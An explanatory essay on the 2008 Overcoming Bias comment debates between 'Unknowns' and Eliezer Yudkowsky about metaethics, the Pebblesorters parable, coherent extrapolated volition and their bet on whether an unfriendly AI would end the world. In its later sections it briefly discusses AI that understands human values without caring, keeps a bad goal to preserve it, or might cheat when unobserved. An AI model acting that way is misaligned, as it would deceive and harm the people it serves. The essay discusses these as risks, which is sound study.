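# "Unknowns" against Eliezer Yudkowsky's metaethics: the Overcoming Bias comment debates of 2008

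## Who was Unknowns, and what was Yudkowsky arguing in 2008?

In the summer of 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), wrote a series of posts about morality on the blog Overcoming Bias. One reader who argued with him in the comments signed as "Unknown" and appears as Unknowns on LessWrong, where the posts and comments later moved. Yudkowsky held that moral claims can be plainly true, that a standard in human minds makes them true, and that a very intelligent machine would have no reason of its own to care about that standard. Unknowns pressed him on whether anything then matters objectively and whether different minds would come to share their values.

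Metaethics is the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true. In *Changing Your Metaethics*, a post from July 2008, Yudkowsky classed "Killing people is wrong" as morality and "You shouldn't kill people because God prohibited it" as metaethics. People agree on the first sort of claim far more easily than on the second. Moral realism is a metaethical position that philosophers define in several ways. Here it means the view that some things matter or are right independently of what any mind values.

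Yudkowsky at first called his subject "metamorality". A commenter named Zubon complained that using his own word for a field with decades of literature made him look ignorant of that literature, and Yudkowsky gave in and changed it. Much of the other vocabulary in the series was still his own.

### The commenter

The public record on Unknowns consists only of the commenter's own posts, which appear under several names. In 2008 other readers replied to "Unknown". After the move to LessWrong, comments with that signature ended up under numbered accounts. In *All of Unknown2's Comments + Replies*, Unknown2 argues about the definition of God, whether anyone could prove an AI safe, and how far Yudkowsky's morality differs from everybody else's. The comments under Unknown3 are similar, and one repeats an earlier forecast about Yudkowsky that appears among Unknown2's comments.

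The account called Unknowns came later. It has two essays from about 2010, on induction and Occam's razor, and two more from about 2014. Its comments continue until about 2015.

The strongest link between these names is a bet. LessWrong's registry of its members' bets lists one between Yudkowsky and "Unknown" over whether a superintelligent AI built with no attention to its goals would end the world. Unknown2's comments include the messages in which the two arranged it. About six years later, the Unknowns account published a post titled "Why I will Win my Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky". The registry lists three other bets with Yudkowsky, each with a member whose name is quite different.

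Unknown2 included some means of recognising the sender in the envelope with the $10 stake, so that no impostor could claim the winnings. When a reader called Ben Jones asked about the terms, Unknown2 explained that this would show only that the claimant had sent the money, not who the claimant was. Yudkowsky may therefore hold the only evidence that could settle the matter.

The arguments are also similar, though this counts for less because plenty of people have had the same thought independently. Unknown2 maintained that a person can be fully deterministic and still unpredictable, because people who were told everything they would do tomorrow would do something else. Around 2015 Unknowns granted much the same point in a debate about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing when someone has already predicted your choice.

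We can only infer that one person wrote everything signed "Unknown" in 2008, since a second visitor could easily have chosen such an ordinary word. Many surviving copies of the threads have also lost their bylines, so the only clue to who wrote some comments is a reply that opens with a name.

### Why an AI builder wanted a theory of "right"

LessWrong's *Metaethics* page dates the series to between June and August 2008. Its central statement, *The Meaning of Right*, went up on 29 July.

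Yudkowsky had a practical reason for writing it. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) had already described the design features he thought a benevolent AI would need. "Friendly AI" is his term for an AI deliberately built to do what is right by human values. Most people can argue about right and wrong without a theory of what the words mean, because they already have a moral sense. But a programmer who wants a machine to do right has to know what to put into it. Yudkowsky gave this as his motive in *The Meaning of Right*, and told everyone else that they could stop arguing about metaethics and return to whatever moral argument they were having before.

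Yudkowsky also wrote *Changing Your Metaethics* partly for people whose theories had led them to bleak conclusions, such as those who had decided that love is a delusion because "real" morality means spreading one's genes. He offered them what he called a line of retreat. If your theory of morality collapsed tomorrow, you could still drag a child off the train tracks, so you can safely examine the theory. Yudkowsky had needed such a retreat himself. In his youth, he had held a position close to the realism he argued against in 2008. He recalled thinking it his duty to stand ready to obey an external, objective morality if he ever discovered one, and coming to doubt even the value of happiness while he waited.

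### What "should" stands for

Before asking what rightness is, Yudkowsky asks how a human brain comes to label things "right", which is a question for cognitive science. He first observes that the label passes backward from effects to their causes. Suppose a train is bearing down on a child and flipping a switch will stop it. If flipping the switch is right, then so is pulling a string attached to the switch, and so is pressing a button that pulls the string.

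A simple planning program works the same way. It searches forward from its available actions, marking every state it could reach, and backward from the outcomes in which the child lives, marking every state that leads to them. It has a plan when the two sets of marked states meet.

This explains how means get their rightness from ends, but not what makes the ends right. If someone says the child should live because the child could grow up to be a great scientist, we can then ask why there should be great scientists. Yudkowsky answers by replacing the word "should" with what it stands for. In the planning program, it stands for "leads to the child living" and nothing more. In a human being, it stands for an enormous computation that takes into account whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and many more questions than anyone could list.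 He calls this computation the rightness-function.

Yudkowsky doesn't think that makes rightness a figment, because a property can depend on a computation and still be something people get right or wrong. He illustrates this with arithmetic. A creature whose brain automatically tagged every group of objects with its remainder after division by five would see a certain "two-ness" in a group of 17. The creature would be wrong to think the two-ness was attached to the objects like a physical label. But 17 does leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and anyone who says 3 is mistaken.

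Yudkowsky's argument depends mostly on the next step, where he reads "right" as a one-place function, R(s), whose only input is the situation s. A two-place function, R(p, s), would also take a person p and judge s by whatever p wants. Because R(s) has no input for the speaker's desires, changing those desires doesn't change its result.

He tests this by supposing that someone slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people. On the two-place reading, killing becomes right for him once the pill takes effect. On the one-place reading, the function's output still depends on whether anyone was killed, so it is the same as before. He might commit murder, but then "something other than morality would be controlling my actions". He says the output stays the same because of what the word "right" refers to, not only because present-day Yudkowsky disapproves of a future Yudkowsky.

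*Changing Your Metaethics* uses a calculator as a comparison. A calculator that works out 2 + 3 is answering a question about numbers, not about what it displays when someone presses those keys. If the calculator were broken so that it showed 6, 2 + 3 would still be 5.

The pill example works well against the view that "right" just means "whatever I happen to want", but it is a weaker defence of this particular function. Someone who had grown up with the desires the pill causes could fix the word "right" to a murderous function, run the same test with a pill that causes kindness, and get an equally steady result.

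A fixed function need not be a known one. Yudkowsky says that nobody can write theirs down, and he includes in it the arguments that would change a person's mind, among them arguments the person has never heard. Present moral opinions are therefore only approximations, which makes room for error. People who thought they should enslave defeated enemies were mistaken, in the ordinary sense of the word. And two people who disagree today are comparing rough guesses at what each would believe after learning every relevant fact and thinking for a million years. Those final beliefs might lie much closer together than the present ones, he writes, "Or it might not." (His plan for an AI that acts on such idealised wishes, coherent extrapolated volition, depends on how much of them people would share.)

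Yudkowsky uses the same account to answer G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher who argued in 1903 that whatever definition of "good" you propose, it still makes sense to ask whether the thing it describes is good. Yudkowsky answers that "this big function" and "right" are two pointers to a single computation. If both were written out in full, asking whether the function is right would amount to asking whether A equals A. He thinks this is why "Why is happiness good?" feels so odd, more like "Why does 4 = 4?" than "Why does 2 + 2 = 4?" His reply assumes that the listener's brain runs the same function as the speaker's.

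Yudkowsky accepts that limit. If three people find a pie, it will occur to all of them that a third each is fair. If one is a psychopath who demands the whole pie, a third each is still fair, but there may be no argument that would persuade the psychopath. He sees no hope of persuading a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that wants only as many paperclips as possible. He thinks the range of possible minds is too wide for any argument to persuade them all. You can't argue a rock into morality, or even into logic, since a mind must already be disposed to draw conclusions from premises before an argument can persuade it.

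This is hard to reject as a claim about all *possible* minds. It is less clear how much an AI builder can learn from it, because the machines people actually build may be a small and rather human-like part of that range.

### The Pebblesorters

In August 2008 Yudkowsky put the same ideas into a parable, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*. The Pebblesorters are an imaginary species who care only about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones, though they can't say what makes a heap correct. They first built small heaps, of 23 or 29 pebbles. Then a leader called Biko declared a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built many more of that size. Over the centuries educated opinion turned against heaps of 91, and the Pebblesorters scattered them all.

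Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957 pebbles. The war ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 pebbles next to a heap of 19, which everyone found strangely persuasive.

A heap is correct when it has a prime number of pebbles, so the Pebblesorters have been testing for primality without having the concept. Biko was wrong because 91 = 7 × 13, and the philosopher won because 1957 = 19 × 103. Yudkowsky never explains the pattern, and at least one reader missed it until another commenter, ShardPhoenix, mentioned prime numbers.

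So the species has its own rightness-function, and Biko's mistake is a real mistake by that function, just as slavery is by the human one. The story also includes cynics, the Heap Relativists, who say that opinions about heaps merely change with fashion and that nothing makes 91 incorrect, but the reader can see that 91 is incorrect because it can be factorised.

The parable's main target is the Pebblesorters who expect a smarter mind to make better heaps. They are about to build self-improving AIs, and the Relativists warn that a machine might settle on heaps of 8. Most Pebblesorters find this absurd, because they think a mind the size of a planet would see that 8 is wrong. If Biko had built an AI to make heaps of 91, they reason, it would have become smart enough to notice the error and change its goal to a sensible number, like 101 or 103. All their experience supports this view. Their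 nearest animal relatives make heaps of 2 or 3 and occasionally an incorrect 9, fish make none, and richer and better educated civilisations have agreed on ever larger heaps. Under the slogan "Smarter minds equal smarter heaps", they start throwing algorithms together at random to build an AI.

Human readers can see the Pebblesorters' mistake because they understand primes but have no wish to spend their lives piling up pebbles. The Pebblesorters' evidence came entirely from creatures that already cared about heaps, or from animals too simple to compete with them, but they generalized from it to all minds. Yudkowsky argues that people make the same mistake when they trust a sufficiently intelligent AI to discover human morality and then act on it.

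ShardPhoenix thought the analogy was strained, since human morality is presumably much more complicated than "prime numbers = good". That is a fair complaint about how much the parable can teach about human disagreement. But it barely weakens the warning about AI, because a more complicated rule is, if anything, harder for a machine to adopt by accident.

Another commenter, Allan Crossman, took the lesson to be that belief in an objective morality is "positively dangerous" for someone building an AI, because the builder will expect the machine to find that morality on its own. Crossman still thought morality might have an objective basis, but had never assumed that minds in general could discover it.

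## If "should" names a human computation, does anything objectively matter?

Unknowns took up this question most directly in a comment under *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*. The surviving copy has no byline, but a LessWrong reader later quoted the opening and credited it to "Unknown". The comment opens with the claim that an AI able to talk with people would end up sharing their morality, and its second paragraph discusses what would be wrong if the AI didn't.

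Unknowns grants that a computation, the test for primes, determines which heaps the Pebblesorters call correct, but says there is no particular reason to use that computation instead of another. If someone built an AI that deliberately made non-prime heaps, the Pebblesorters would be appalled, but there would be "no objective problem with this". Unknowns says the same of an AI that turns people into paperclips, and concludes that builders needn't worry about Friendliness. If anything matters, an AI will discover it, and if nothing does, people have no reason to complain about anything, "not even being made into paperclips".

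In the crucial sentence, Unknowns wrote "So there's no reason to program an AI without regard for Friendlieness" but almost certainly meant "with regard". As written, the sentence warns against ignoring Friendliness, which does not fit what follows. The bet with Yudkowsky also supports this reading, since Unknowns bet money that the world would survive an AI built with no attention to its goals.

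With that repair, the argument runs:

1. Either something matters objectively or nothing does.
2. If something does, a superintelligent AI will discover it.
3. An AI that discovers what matters will act on it.
4. If nothing matters objectively, then nothing matters at all, including the end of humanity.
5. So nobody has a reason to build an AI with special regard for Friendliness.

Unknowns leaves the third premise unstated, but without it the AI could learn what matters and carry on making paperclips.

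The argument is meant to show that careful design gains nothing whether or not anything matters. But if nothing matters, careful design also loses nothing, so that possibility gives a builder no reason to choose or avoid it. The practical conclusion therefore depends on premises 2 and 3, which have to be close to certain. Even a one-in-ten chance that something matters and the AI misses or ignores it gives a builder some reason to take care.

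### Allan Crossman and TGGP

Another reader, Crossman, had said that belief in an objective morality was dangerous for an AI builder. Unknowns called that "a completely subjective statement", but Crossman was talking about the effects of holding the belief. He recommended Yudkowsky's view on pragmatic grounds, as the best one for an AI builder to have.

Unknowns's reply is half right. The claim that a builder who trusts the machine to find morality will skip the safety work, and so make a disaster more likely, is an ordinary factual one. Calling the disaster bad is a further claim, which on Yudkowsky's account does depend on a human standard. But the word "dangerous" always combines a factual claim with a standard of what counts as harm. Arsenic is dangerous to people whether or not human survival matters objectively, and the warning's dependence on a human standard is no reason to ignore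 it.

TGGP attacked the idea of moral progress in the thread, arguing that if growing agreement about heaps shows that a civilisation is getting nearer the truth, then fish must be the nearest, because they never disagree. Someone writing as a Pebblesorter replied that the fish agree only because they are layabouts who build nothing. TGGP then suggested considering the Pebpanzees, the Pebblesorters' nearest animal relatives, instead, and asked whether they disagreed more than the Pebblesorters did.

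TGGP also doubted that the parable applied much to human beings. No philosopher has ever settled a human moral dispute as neatly as the heaps of 103 and 19 settled the war, and human motives are too jumbled to expect it. Unknowns thought the parable supported TGGP because a rule can explain everything a species approves of without giving anyone else a reason to adopt it.

### If something matters

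Premise 2 is in doubt if Crossman was right not to assume that minds in general could discover an objective morality. Another reader in the thread suggested that AIs might not be smart enough to find an absolute morality, or might settle on one that required great consideration for other AIs and none for humans, much as many people exclude animals from theirs.

A month earlier, readers had argued over how anyone could find moral facts under Yudkowsky's post *Is Morality Given?*, though none of the comments can be tied to Unknowns. One of them, Dynamically Linked, held that game theory, evolution and the spread of ideas completely explain why murder seems wrong to us. If so, murder would seem wrong to us whether or not it was objectively wrong, so the feeling is no evidence either way.

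Another reader, Constant, thought this argument proved too much. Evolution and experience also explain why we think 5 is prime, but that belief still depends on the fact. People failed to factorise 5 because it is prime. Moral facts might shape experience in the same way.

The economist Robin Hanson, who blogged alongside Yudkowsky at Overcoming Bias, said evolution could obviously favour an ability to see light, but asked what pressure could produce an ability to see morality. One commenter proposed that moral truths might correspond roughly to what keeps things in existence, so creatures that perceived them would tend to survive. Hanson told another reader, who had suggested something similar, that we would feel that helpful social norms were right even if the truth were the opposite. He said mathematicians can use contradictions to rule out things that might have followed from their axioms,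 and scientists can throw out theories that fail experiments, but we have "nothing remotely similar in morals".

Hanson seems to have the stronger argument here. Even if morality did correspond to what keeps human societies going, an AI could learn all about it without itself needing a human society.

Premise 3 is harder to defend. One reader replied to Unknowns that anyone reading the parable is smart enough to tell that 8 is incorrect, and asked whether Unknowns would now devote a lifetime to making prime-numbered piles. Another wrote that nobody doubted a superintelligent AI would know what we want; the problem was that "it might not care". These replies are damaging because they rely only on Unknowns's own example. Whether a number is prime is about as objective as facts get, and any competent mind can discover it, but it motivates only the Pebblesorters.

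A moral realist can answer that primes are a bad comparison, because moral facts are supposed to give you reasons to act and arithmetical facts aren't. *Is Morality Given?* responds to this in a dialogue between two invented speakers, Subhan and Obert, neither of whom represents Yudkowsky's own position. Subhan asks how a morality independent of all human preference would differ from a stone tablet reading "Thou Shalt Murder", with no justification attached. Wherever the command came from, you would still have to decide whether to obey it. Yudkowsky later made much the same point in his own voice in *The Meaning of Right*, where he asked why anyone should pay attention to value labels on electrons even if physicists found some. A reader commented there that even humans can judge an act to be wrong and do it anyway.

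The tablet raises a further difficulty for Unknowns. If the AI finds what objectively matters and it turns out to be terrible for people, the argument implies that the builders should still let the AI act on it. One reader of the parable, who was inclined to think morality is built into the universe, noticed that a Friendly AI would then be one designed not to follow its conscience. A consistent realist might accept that and give up on Friendliness. But anyone who finds it reassuring that the AI "will find it" is probably assuming that whatever it finds will be good for humans.

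### If nothing matters

The surviving thread doesn't show whether Yudkowsky replied to Unknowns, but he had already answered premise 4 in *The Meaning of Right*, less than two weeks earlier. He compares objective value to an XML tag, a label that programmers attach to data, and says that physical events have no such tags. He says some people treat the missing tag as if it were present with a value of zero, then treat the zero as an instruction to wear black and write gloomy poetry.

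He means that a missing rating isn't a low rating. A house isn't worthless just because no surveyor has valued it. Premise 4 moves from "nothing outside minds gives this value" to "this has no value", which only follows if value has to come from outside minds.

Unknowns does seem to have felt that a great deal depended on an objective source. In another discussion, some readers claimed that no one would behave differently if nothing was right or wrong. Unknowns replied, in a comment now under the Unknown3 account, that at least one person certainly would.

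Yudkowsky can't refute somebody like that, because he relies on his readers still wanting to save the child on the train tracks after their theory of morality has collapsed. But a reader who stops wanting to has no argument for stopping, either. Yudkowsky wishes he could have asked his younger self: if you know nothing about what you should do, how do you know that the whole of morality isn't "Do whatever Emperor Ming says"? To reject Emperor Ming you must already be using some standard, and you also need one to judge people and paperclips equally worthless.

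Yudkowsky doesn't offer objective value in the sense Unknowns wanted. He tells readers who hoped for a source of morality outside humanity that he can't give it back to them, and asks why they would want it. So he accepts that nothing matters independently of what any mind values, but he denies that this gives you any reason to be indifferent to being turned into paperclips.

### The charge of arbitrariness

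That still leaves the question of why anyone should use the human computation and not another. A commenter called Yvain argued that a moral system's verdicts are no more arbitrary than the statement that a number is prime, but that which system a species has is arbitrary. Someone objected that human morality is mostly about avoiding harm, which hardly seems arbitrary. The person who replied said that "avoid harm" is, from an objective point of view, as arbitrary as piling up pebbles, but still preferred a free and prosperous utopia to being converted into paperclips. It is consistent to accept Unknowns's premise in this way without drawing Unknowns's conclusion.

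Yudkowsky objects to the premise, or at least to this way of putting it. In *The Meaning of Right*, he argues that what counts as an argument is itself part of the rightness-function, so there is no neutral position from which to ask for a reason to use it. You can't step outside morality to justify it, any more than you can step outside modus ponens, the rule that takes you from "A" and "if A then B" to "B".

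He went further in a later exchange under the parable. A reader had invented a Pebblesorter sage who taught that the only path to enlightenment was to build no heaps, and the other Pebblesorters killed him. Yudkowsky replied that they "Pebblesorter::should have". The notation comes from the programming language C++, where a prefix shows which vocabulary a name belongs to, and he explained that the same name in two vocabularies has two unrelated meanings. In his view, then, the Pebblesorters aren't talking about what they should do, so they don't hold a rival opinion about it.

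Another reader wrote a sequel about the Pebblesorters based on this defence. A brilliant Pebblesorter researcher plans an AI that will follow the rule behind all Pebblesorter judgements. A Heap Relativist asks why that rule should be privileged. The researcher replies that "right" simply means the computation Pebblesorters use, and that aliens who disagree aren't right. The AI then starts making the universe correct. The Relativist, the last survivor, achieves enlightenment while turning into part of a heap of 300007 pebbles.

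The joke is fair, because every step of Yudkowsky's defence works equally well for a species whose rule would kill us or the species itself. He can accept this, since it gives humans no reason to switch rules. But his defence doesn't satisfy people who wanted to hear that the human rule is better by a non-human standard. A reader of *The Meaning of Right* made the same complaint about the Nazis. If their deepest standard really differed from ours, and they hadn't just misapplied a shared one, this reader wanted to be able to call it inferior, not merely different.

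### Chappell on how "right" gets its meaning

The philosopher Richard Chappell was concerned more with what Yudkowsky's theory implies about the meaning of "right" than with what matters. Yudkowsky quotes an early version of the objection in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, from August 2008. Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't. If Bob's "wrong" means "prohibited by Bob's norms" and Sally's means "prohibited by Sally's norms", both may be speaking the truth and they aren't disagreeing. In the conversation Yudkowsky writes for them, Bob and Sally accept that they might mean different things by "right", since neither can inspect their own moral standard in full. But the two standards are probably similar enough that they should keep arguing as if they mean the same thing until someone shows otherwise.

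Chappell developed the objection in a LessWrong discussion in 2011, where he separated what a word means from what *gives* it that meaning. On his reading, "right" in Yudkowsky's theory means something like "promotes X, Y and Z", and a change in the speaker's desires, as with the murder pill, doesn't alter that meaning. But the word has that meaning only because the speaker, after some idealising, values X, Y and Z. If Chappell had a serial killer's basic values, he would be speaking a slightly different language, in which "Murder is right!" would be true. So the theory is still relativist about how the word gets its meaning, though not about what it means.

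Chappell thought two results of this were implausible. People with different fundamental values would be talking past each other, and anyone could know, without investigating anything, that their own fundamental values were right.

The best reply came from a commenter who accepted most of the analysis but denied that any theory could be as objective as Chappell asked. The commenter argued that information about morality exists only in the minds of complex creatures like us, and that you can't extract it from a paperclip maximizer. On this view, people can still be wrong about what is right, because they don't fully know their own deepest values. Another reader added that the same uncertainty would make many disagreements look fundamental when they aren't.

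This deals well with everyday arguments, but less well with a case that Chappell stipulated, in which two people would still differ about abortion whatever they learned. He insisted that they would be disagreeing, and most English speakers would probably side with him. He also pointed out that even if objective morality is impossible, that is no reason to prefer Yudkowsky's theory to an error theory, the view that moral claims are meant to describe objective facts but fail because there aren't any. Yudkowsky and an error theorist could agree about everything that exists and still disagree about whether "right" was ever supposed to name something more.

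Unknowns's argument under the parable doesn't depend on what "right" means. Unknowns complained that no standard, whatever we call it, makes human extinction matter objectively, and drew a conclusion about how to build an AI. Chappell's objection leads to no such conclusion. He would call aliens who want to eat babies unreasonable, but that wouldn't stop them, and it wouldn't stop an AI. Unknowns came closer to Chappell's worry in a different comment, also under the Unknown3 account, calling it disturbing that if morality is an extrapolation of each person's desires, the same act might be moral for one person and immoral for another.

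## Would a superintelligent AI, or humanity itself, converge on shared values?

Unknowns dismissed the need for Friendliness in a comment on *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, beginning with an argument that doesn't depend on whether anything matters objectively. Unknowns wrote that a superintelligent AI would easily see that the Pebblesorters were talking about prime numbers, even though they hadn't noticed. If they programmed it to make "correct" heaps, it would never make heaps of 8, 9 or 1957. Unknowns thought that, in the same way, anyone who builds an AI that can really communicate with human beings will give it a morality similar to theirs "without even trying".

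For this to work, the AI has to recognise the rule behind people's judgements, its builders have to make that rule its goal, and the AI has to act on the goal once it is powerful. Unknowns argues only for the first of these.

### Recognising the rule

Unknowns is probably right about the pebbles. The Pebblesorters' verdicts fit a short, simple rule, and an AI able to outthink them would surely try it. But examples alone don't determine the rule. An AI that saw only heaps of 2 to 48 pebbles could conclude that the correct heaps are the primes, or that they are the heaps that don't divide evenly by 2, 3 or 5, with heaps of 2, 3 and 5 themselves as exceptions. Both rules fit every heap it has seen, but the second, clumsier one also counts 49, 91 and 1957 as correct, though none of them is prime.

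A clever AI would prefer the primes because the other rule is contrived. This choice would have been harder to justify in Biko's day, when his followers would have told the AI that 91, which is not prime, was correct. The AI would have had to treat their answer as a mistake in applying a standard they really held. People have often disagreed about which moral opinions are mistakes of this kind.

In July 2012, when LessWrong readers were rereading the 2008 posts in order, one of them answered Unknowns with a short scene. The Pebblesorters have built their AI and are debating whether to switch it on. An elder is sure that it will make correct heaps, because correctness is too obvious for anything so smart to miss. Unknowns agrees, but for a better reason: primes are a basic part of mathematics, and a machine that couldn't find such a simple pattern could hardly be powerful. The project's critic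 replies, "What the hell are prime numbers?"

The elder and Unknowns make the same prediction, but only Unknowns has grounds for it, because Unknowns already knows the rule. The reader wrote that we are more like the elder when it comes to human morality. Even for a concept as simple as primes, the reader was only "pretty sure".

This is a good objection to Unknowns's confidence, but it doesn't show that the AI would fail. Children learn to speak grammatically although nobody can write down the whole grammar, and a machine might learn a moral standard the same way. The builders would still have no way to check what it had learned. Another reader of the parable imagined a properly working AI that tells the Pebblesorters to build a heap of 108,301. The number is prime, but the Pebblesorters can't tell, and their legislatures spend a decade debating whether the heap is correct.

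### Knowing and caring

Neither AI in the parable has the goal that Unknowns assumed. The Pebblesorters' own AI would come out of random algorithms, and they imagine Biko building one whose only goal is to make heaps of 91. Biko's AI would discover that 91 isn't prime, and might understand better than Biko why later Pebblesorters would scatter its heaps. But it would have no reason to stop making them, because changing its goal to heaps of 101 would lead to fewer heaps of 91.

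Most of the difficulty lies in meeting Unknowns's condition, "as long as they programmed the AI to make 'correct' heaps". Yvain similarly argued in the thread that an AI could follow our moral system as well as we do, or better, but would first have to want to. If the Pebblesorters just told their AI to do whatever seemed right to it, it would be no more likely to start making prime heaps than an AI given the same instruction by humans. Yvain expected it to sit there inertly or fail spectacularly.

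Humans show the same gap between knowing and caring. Natural selection shaped us to leave as many surviving children as possible, and we have known this for some time, yet very few men donate to every sperm bank that will accept them. Yudkowsky has used this comparison himself.

Unknowns could answer that builders who talk to their AI will tell it to do what is right, and that it will know what they mean. But to hold a conversation, the AI only needs a good model of what other people value, which it can have without sharing those values. A con artist, for example, needs an excellent model of what his victims value and uses it to take their money.

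Unknowns's own view of intelligence also makes it hard to be certain that the AI would act on the goal. In comments under the Unknown2 account, Unknowns argued that nobody could prove that an intelligent chess player would make only legal moves, because it could consider cheating when you weren't looking, and that for similar reasons nobody could prove that an AI wouldn't turn the universe into paperclips. Unknowns thought it might still be easy to show that this was unlikely, just as Unknowns was unlikely to commit suicide. But we judge the risk of suicide from long experience of human beings, and nobody had any experience of superintelligent machines.

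Language models, which learn by predicting huge amounts of human writing, are the nearest thing to a test of "without even trying". They discuss ethics fluently although nobody wrote a definition of "right" into them, so Unknowns was right to expect machines to pick up human standards from human language. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that this counted against older warnings about how hard it would be to specify human values. Yudkowsky replied that the hard part had always been getting those values into an AI's preferences rather than its picture of the world. Developers now attempt this with further training, and the results depend on the method. *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) describes training older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly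 on cases like the test also improved its scores there, but not its results in separate audits. Some trained values therefore carry over to new situations, but only after considerable deliberate effort.

### Goals that many minds might share

Some readers of the parable hoped that intelligence itself would lead minds to shared values, whatever people taught them. One suggested that creativity goes with a capacity for boredom, so any superintelligence would value variety. The same reader thought it would probably like complicated things too, because hard problems are more rewarding than easy ones. These preferences might give an AI a reason to preserve us, but it might also find variety elsewhere, and liking complicated things doesn't mean wanting them to be happy.

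Another argument in 2008 came from Roko, a frequent commenter, who pointed out that almost any agent does better with more resources and knowledge, whatever its goals. A very large set of agents, each considered in isolation, would therefore agree about what to do. A critic asked Roko to imagine one agent that wants as much suffering as possible and another that wants as much pleasure as possible. Each wants power for agents like itself and would rather the other had none, so agreeing about means only gives them more to fight over.

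### Do human beings share one morality?

Yudkowsky hoped that people might share enough values with one another, though he didn't expect every possible mind to share them. His proposal for a Friendly AI, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), depends on this agreement among people. The AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act on those wishes where they agree.

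One reader asked what CEV would do for the Pebblesorters, and thought it would be malfunctioning pretty badly if it kept sorting pebbles. Another had assumed that sorting pebbles would mean it was working well. The second reading is better, because Yudkowsky meant CEV to carry out the values of the minds it starts from, not to find a morality for all minds.

Yudkowsky expected humans to agree mainly because they have much the same brains. Complex machinery in an animal depends on many genes, and a gene that is useful only alongside the others can't spread until they are already common. The machinery therefore ends up in nearly every member of the species, so nearly everyone should have a moral sense, just as nearly everyone has a liver. He therefore thought that Bob and Sally, who disagreed about abortion, probably had similar standards.

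A reader of the parable doubted this. The Pebblesorters would stop disagreeing if they were better at arithmetic, but the reader thought humans had no such common standard, either conscious or "waiting to emerge".

Unknowns's doubts were about Yudkowsky in particular. On 29 December 2008 Yudkowsky published *Amputation of Destiny*, a post about the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels where immensely intelligent machines called Minds look after contented humans. Yudkowsky complained that the Minds had taken over as the main characters. He suspected that people who already had long lives, good health and room to grow would rather not have such beings above them, at least for now. Unknowns commented, "My guess is that Eliezer will be horrified at the results of CEV". Unknowns added that most people would be happy with it, and that this was obvious from how far Yudkowsky's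 personal morality diverged from that of the human race.

The prediction is a problem for Unknowns's argument about AI. Yudkowsky communicates well with other people, so if what they want would horrify him, being able to communicate with people doesn't guarantee a similar morality, even within one species. Unknowns could reply that Yudkowsky is still much closer to other people than a paperclip maximizer is. That is true, but the closer he is to them, the harder it is to explain why what they want would horrify him.

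Yudkowsky considered several explanations for the divergence. He might have moved further than most people towards reflective equilibrium, the state in which your principles and your judgements about particular cases fit together after long thought. He might have made unusual mistakes in answering a question that everyone shares. He might be "an evil mutant", or have fallen into an uncommon but self-consistent set of values.

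CEV handles some of these possibilities better than others. If Yudkowsky is ahead of other people, or just mistaken, more knowledge and thought should lead them to agree. His present horror would then mean no more than a Pebblesorter's horror at a heap of 108,301. But if he is a mutant, or has settled into different, stable values, the disagreement will last.

Carl Shulman, another commenter, suggested that upbringing might be the cause. Children can pick up many different basic moral concerns, such as who belongs to their group and what is impure, and a childhood of science fiction and Modern Orthodox Judaism might have given Yudkowsky unusual values without any mutation. Yudkowsky said he would count that as the uncommon but self-consistent case. Shulman then asked why he had singled out genes, when infections, nutrition or the order in which someone heard two arguments could also determine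 what they concluded on reflection.

This weakens the argument from shared brains more than Yudkowsky's reply suggests. Nearly everyone is born able to learn a language, but nobody expects that enough thought would lead us all to speak the same one. In another LessWrong discussion, someone answered the worry about the order of arguments by saying that people dislike having values that depend on such accidents, so they would each keep reflecting until they found a stable set. But those sets could all be different.

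More knowledge should still remove many disagreements. One LessWrong contributor argued that a Catholic and someone who thinks only pleasure and pain matter need not end up disagreeing, because Catholicism is false and wouldn't survive enough reflection. Another, replying to similar predictions, noted that people often expect everyone else's corrected values to match their own current values.

Hanson agreed with Unknowns about Yudkowsky. He saw little evidence that Yudkowsky differed from other people mainly because he was closer to reflective equilibrium, and he wanted arguments instead of "wish lists". Yudkowsky asked what an argument about ultimate values could consist of, beyond sharing the mental images that produce them. This reply is fair if the listener's brain responds to the images in the same way. But when the post asked whether readers would want new superintelligences nearby,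 one said they definitely would, for the sake of diversity.

However, CEV doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's tastes being typical. It could horrify him and please nearly everyone else while still working roughly as he designed it. He didn't want to decide humanity's future on his own authority, so the proposal, as he wrote in the same post, "carefully avoids filling in any moral parameters not yet determined".

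People with unusual values have more reason to worry. Baughn replied to Unknowns that Yudkowsky wouldn't be the only one horrified, since "Median humanity scares me", and asked whether it would be fair to make a CEV just for geeks, then answered, "No, but I'm not sure how much I care." Another commenter took comfort from the subcultures that already diverge from most of humanity, but someone replied that they may exist only because eradicating them would take too much effort.

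In another comment, Unknowns returned to Yudkowsky's "disagreement with the human race about morality". Yudkowsky had warned that people who enhanced their brains might not notice their goals shifting a little at a time. Unknowns replied that this already happens to everyone, and that people tend to be happy about it because the change is an improvement when judged by their new goals.

But almost any change of goals would pass that test. A reader called Houshalter pointed out that you wouldn't regret deleting your intelligence entirely once you had done it, but you don't want to do it now. Another, johnlawrenceaspden, said that ordinary changes of heart rarely turn people into sadists, and that few of those who do become sadists have godlike powers. Yudkowsky had argued in *Invisible Frameworks* (August 2008) that you always use your present standards when you consider changing your morals.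 It also matters for CEV whether people would approve of the result beforehand or only after it had changed them.

### The bet

Earlier in December 2008, Unknowns and Yudkowsky had made their bet about an AI built without regard for Friendliness. Yudkowsky took $10 immediately and would owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if the world survived. LessWrong's registry lists the bet among those "decided eventually".

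Yudkowsky needed the money in advance because he could not collect it after the end of the world. At those odds, Unknowns needed only a 1% chance of winning to break even, or about 4% if the $10 could otherwise have earned 5% a year above inflation for 30 years. The bet is therefore better evidence of Yudkowsky's confidence than of Unknowns's. Unknowns told him that his overconfidence would cost him, but admitted moving very slightly towards his position because he was willing to bet at all.

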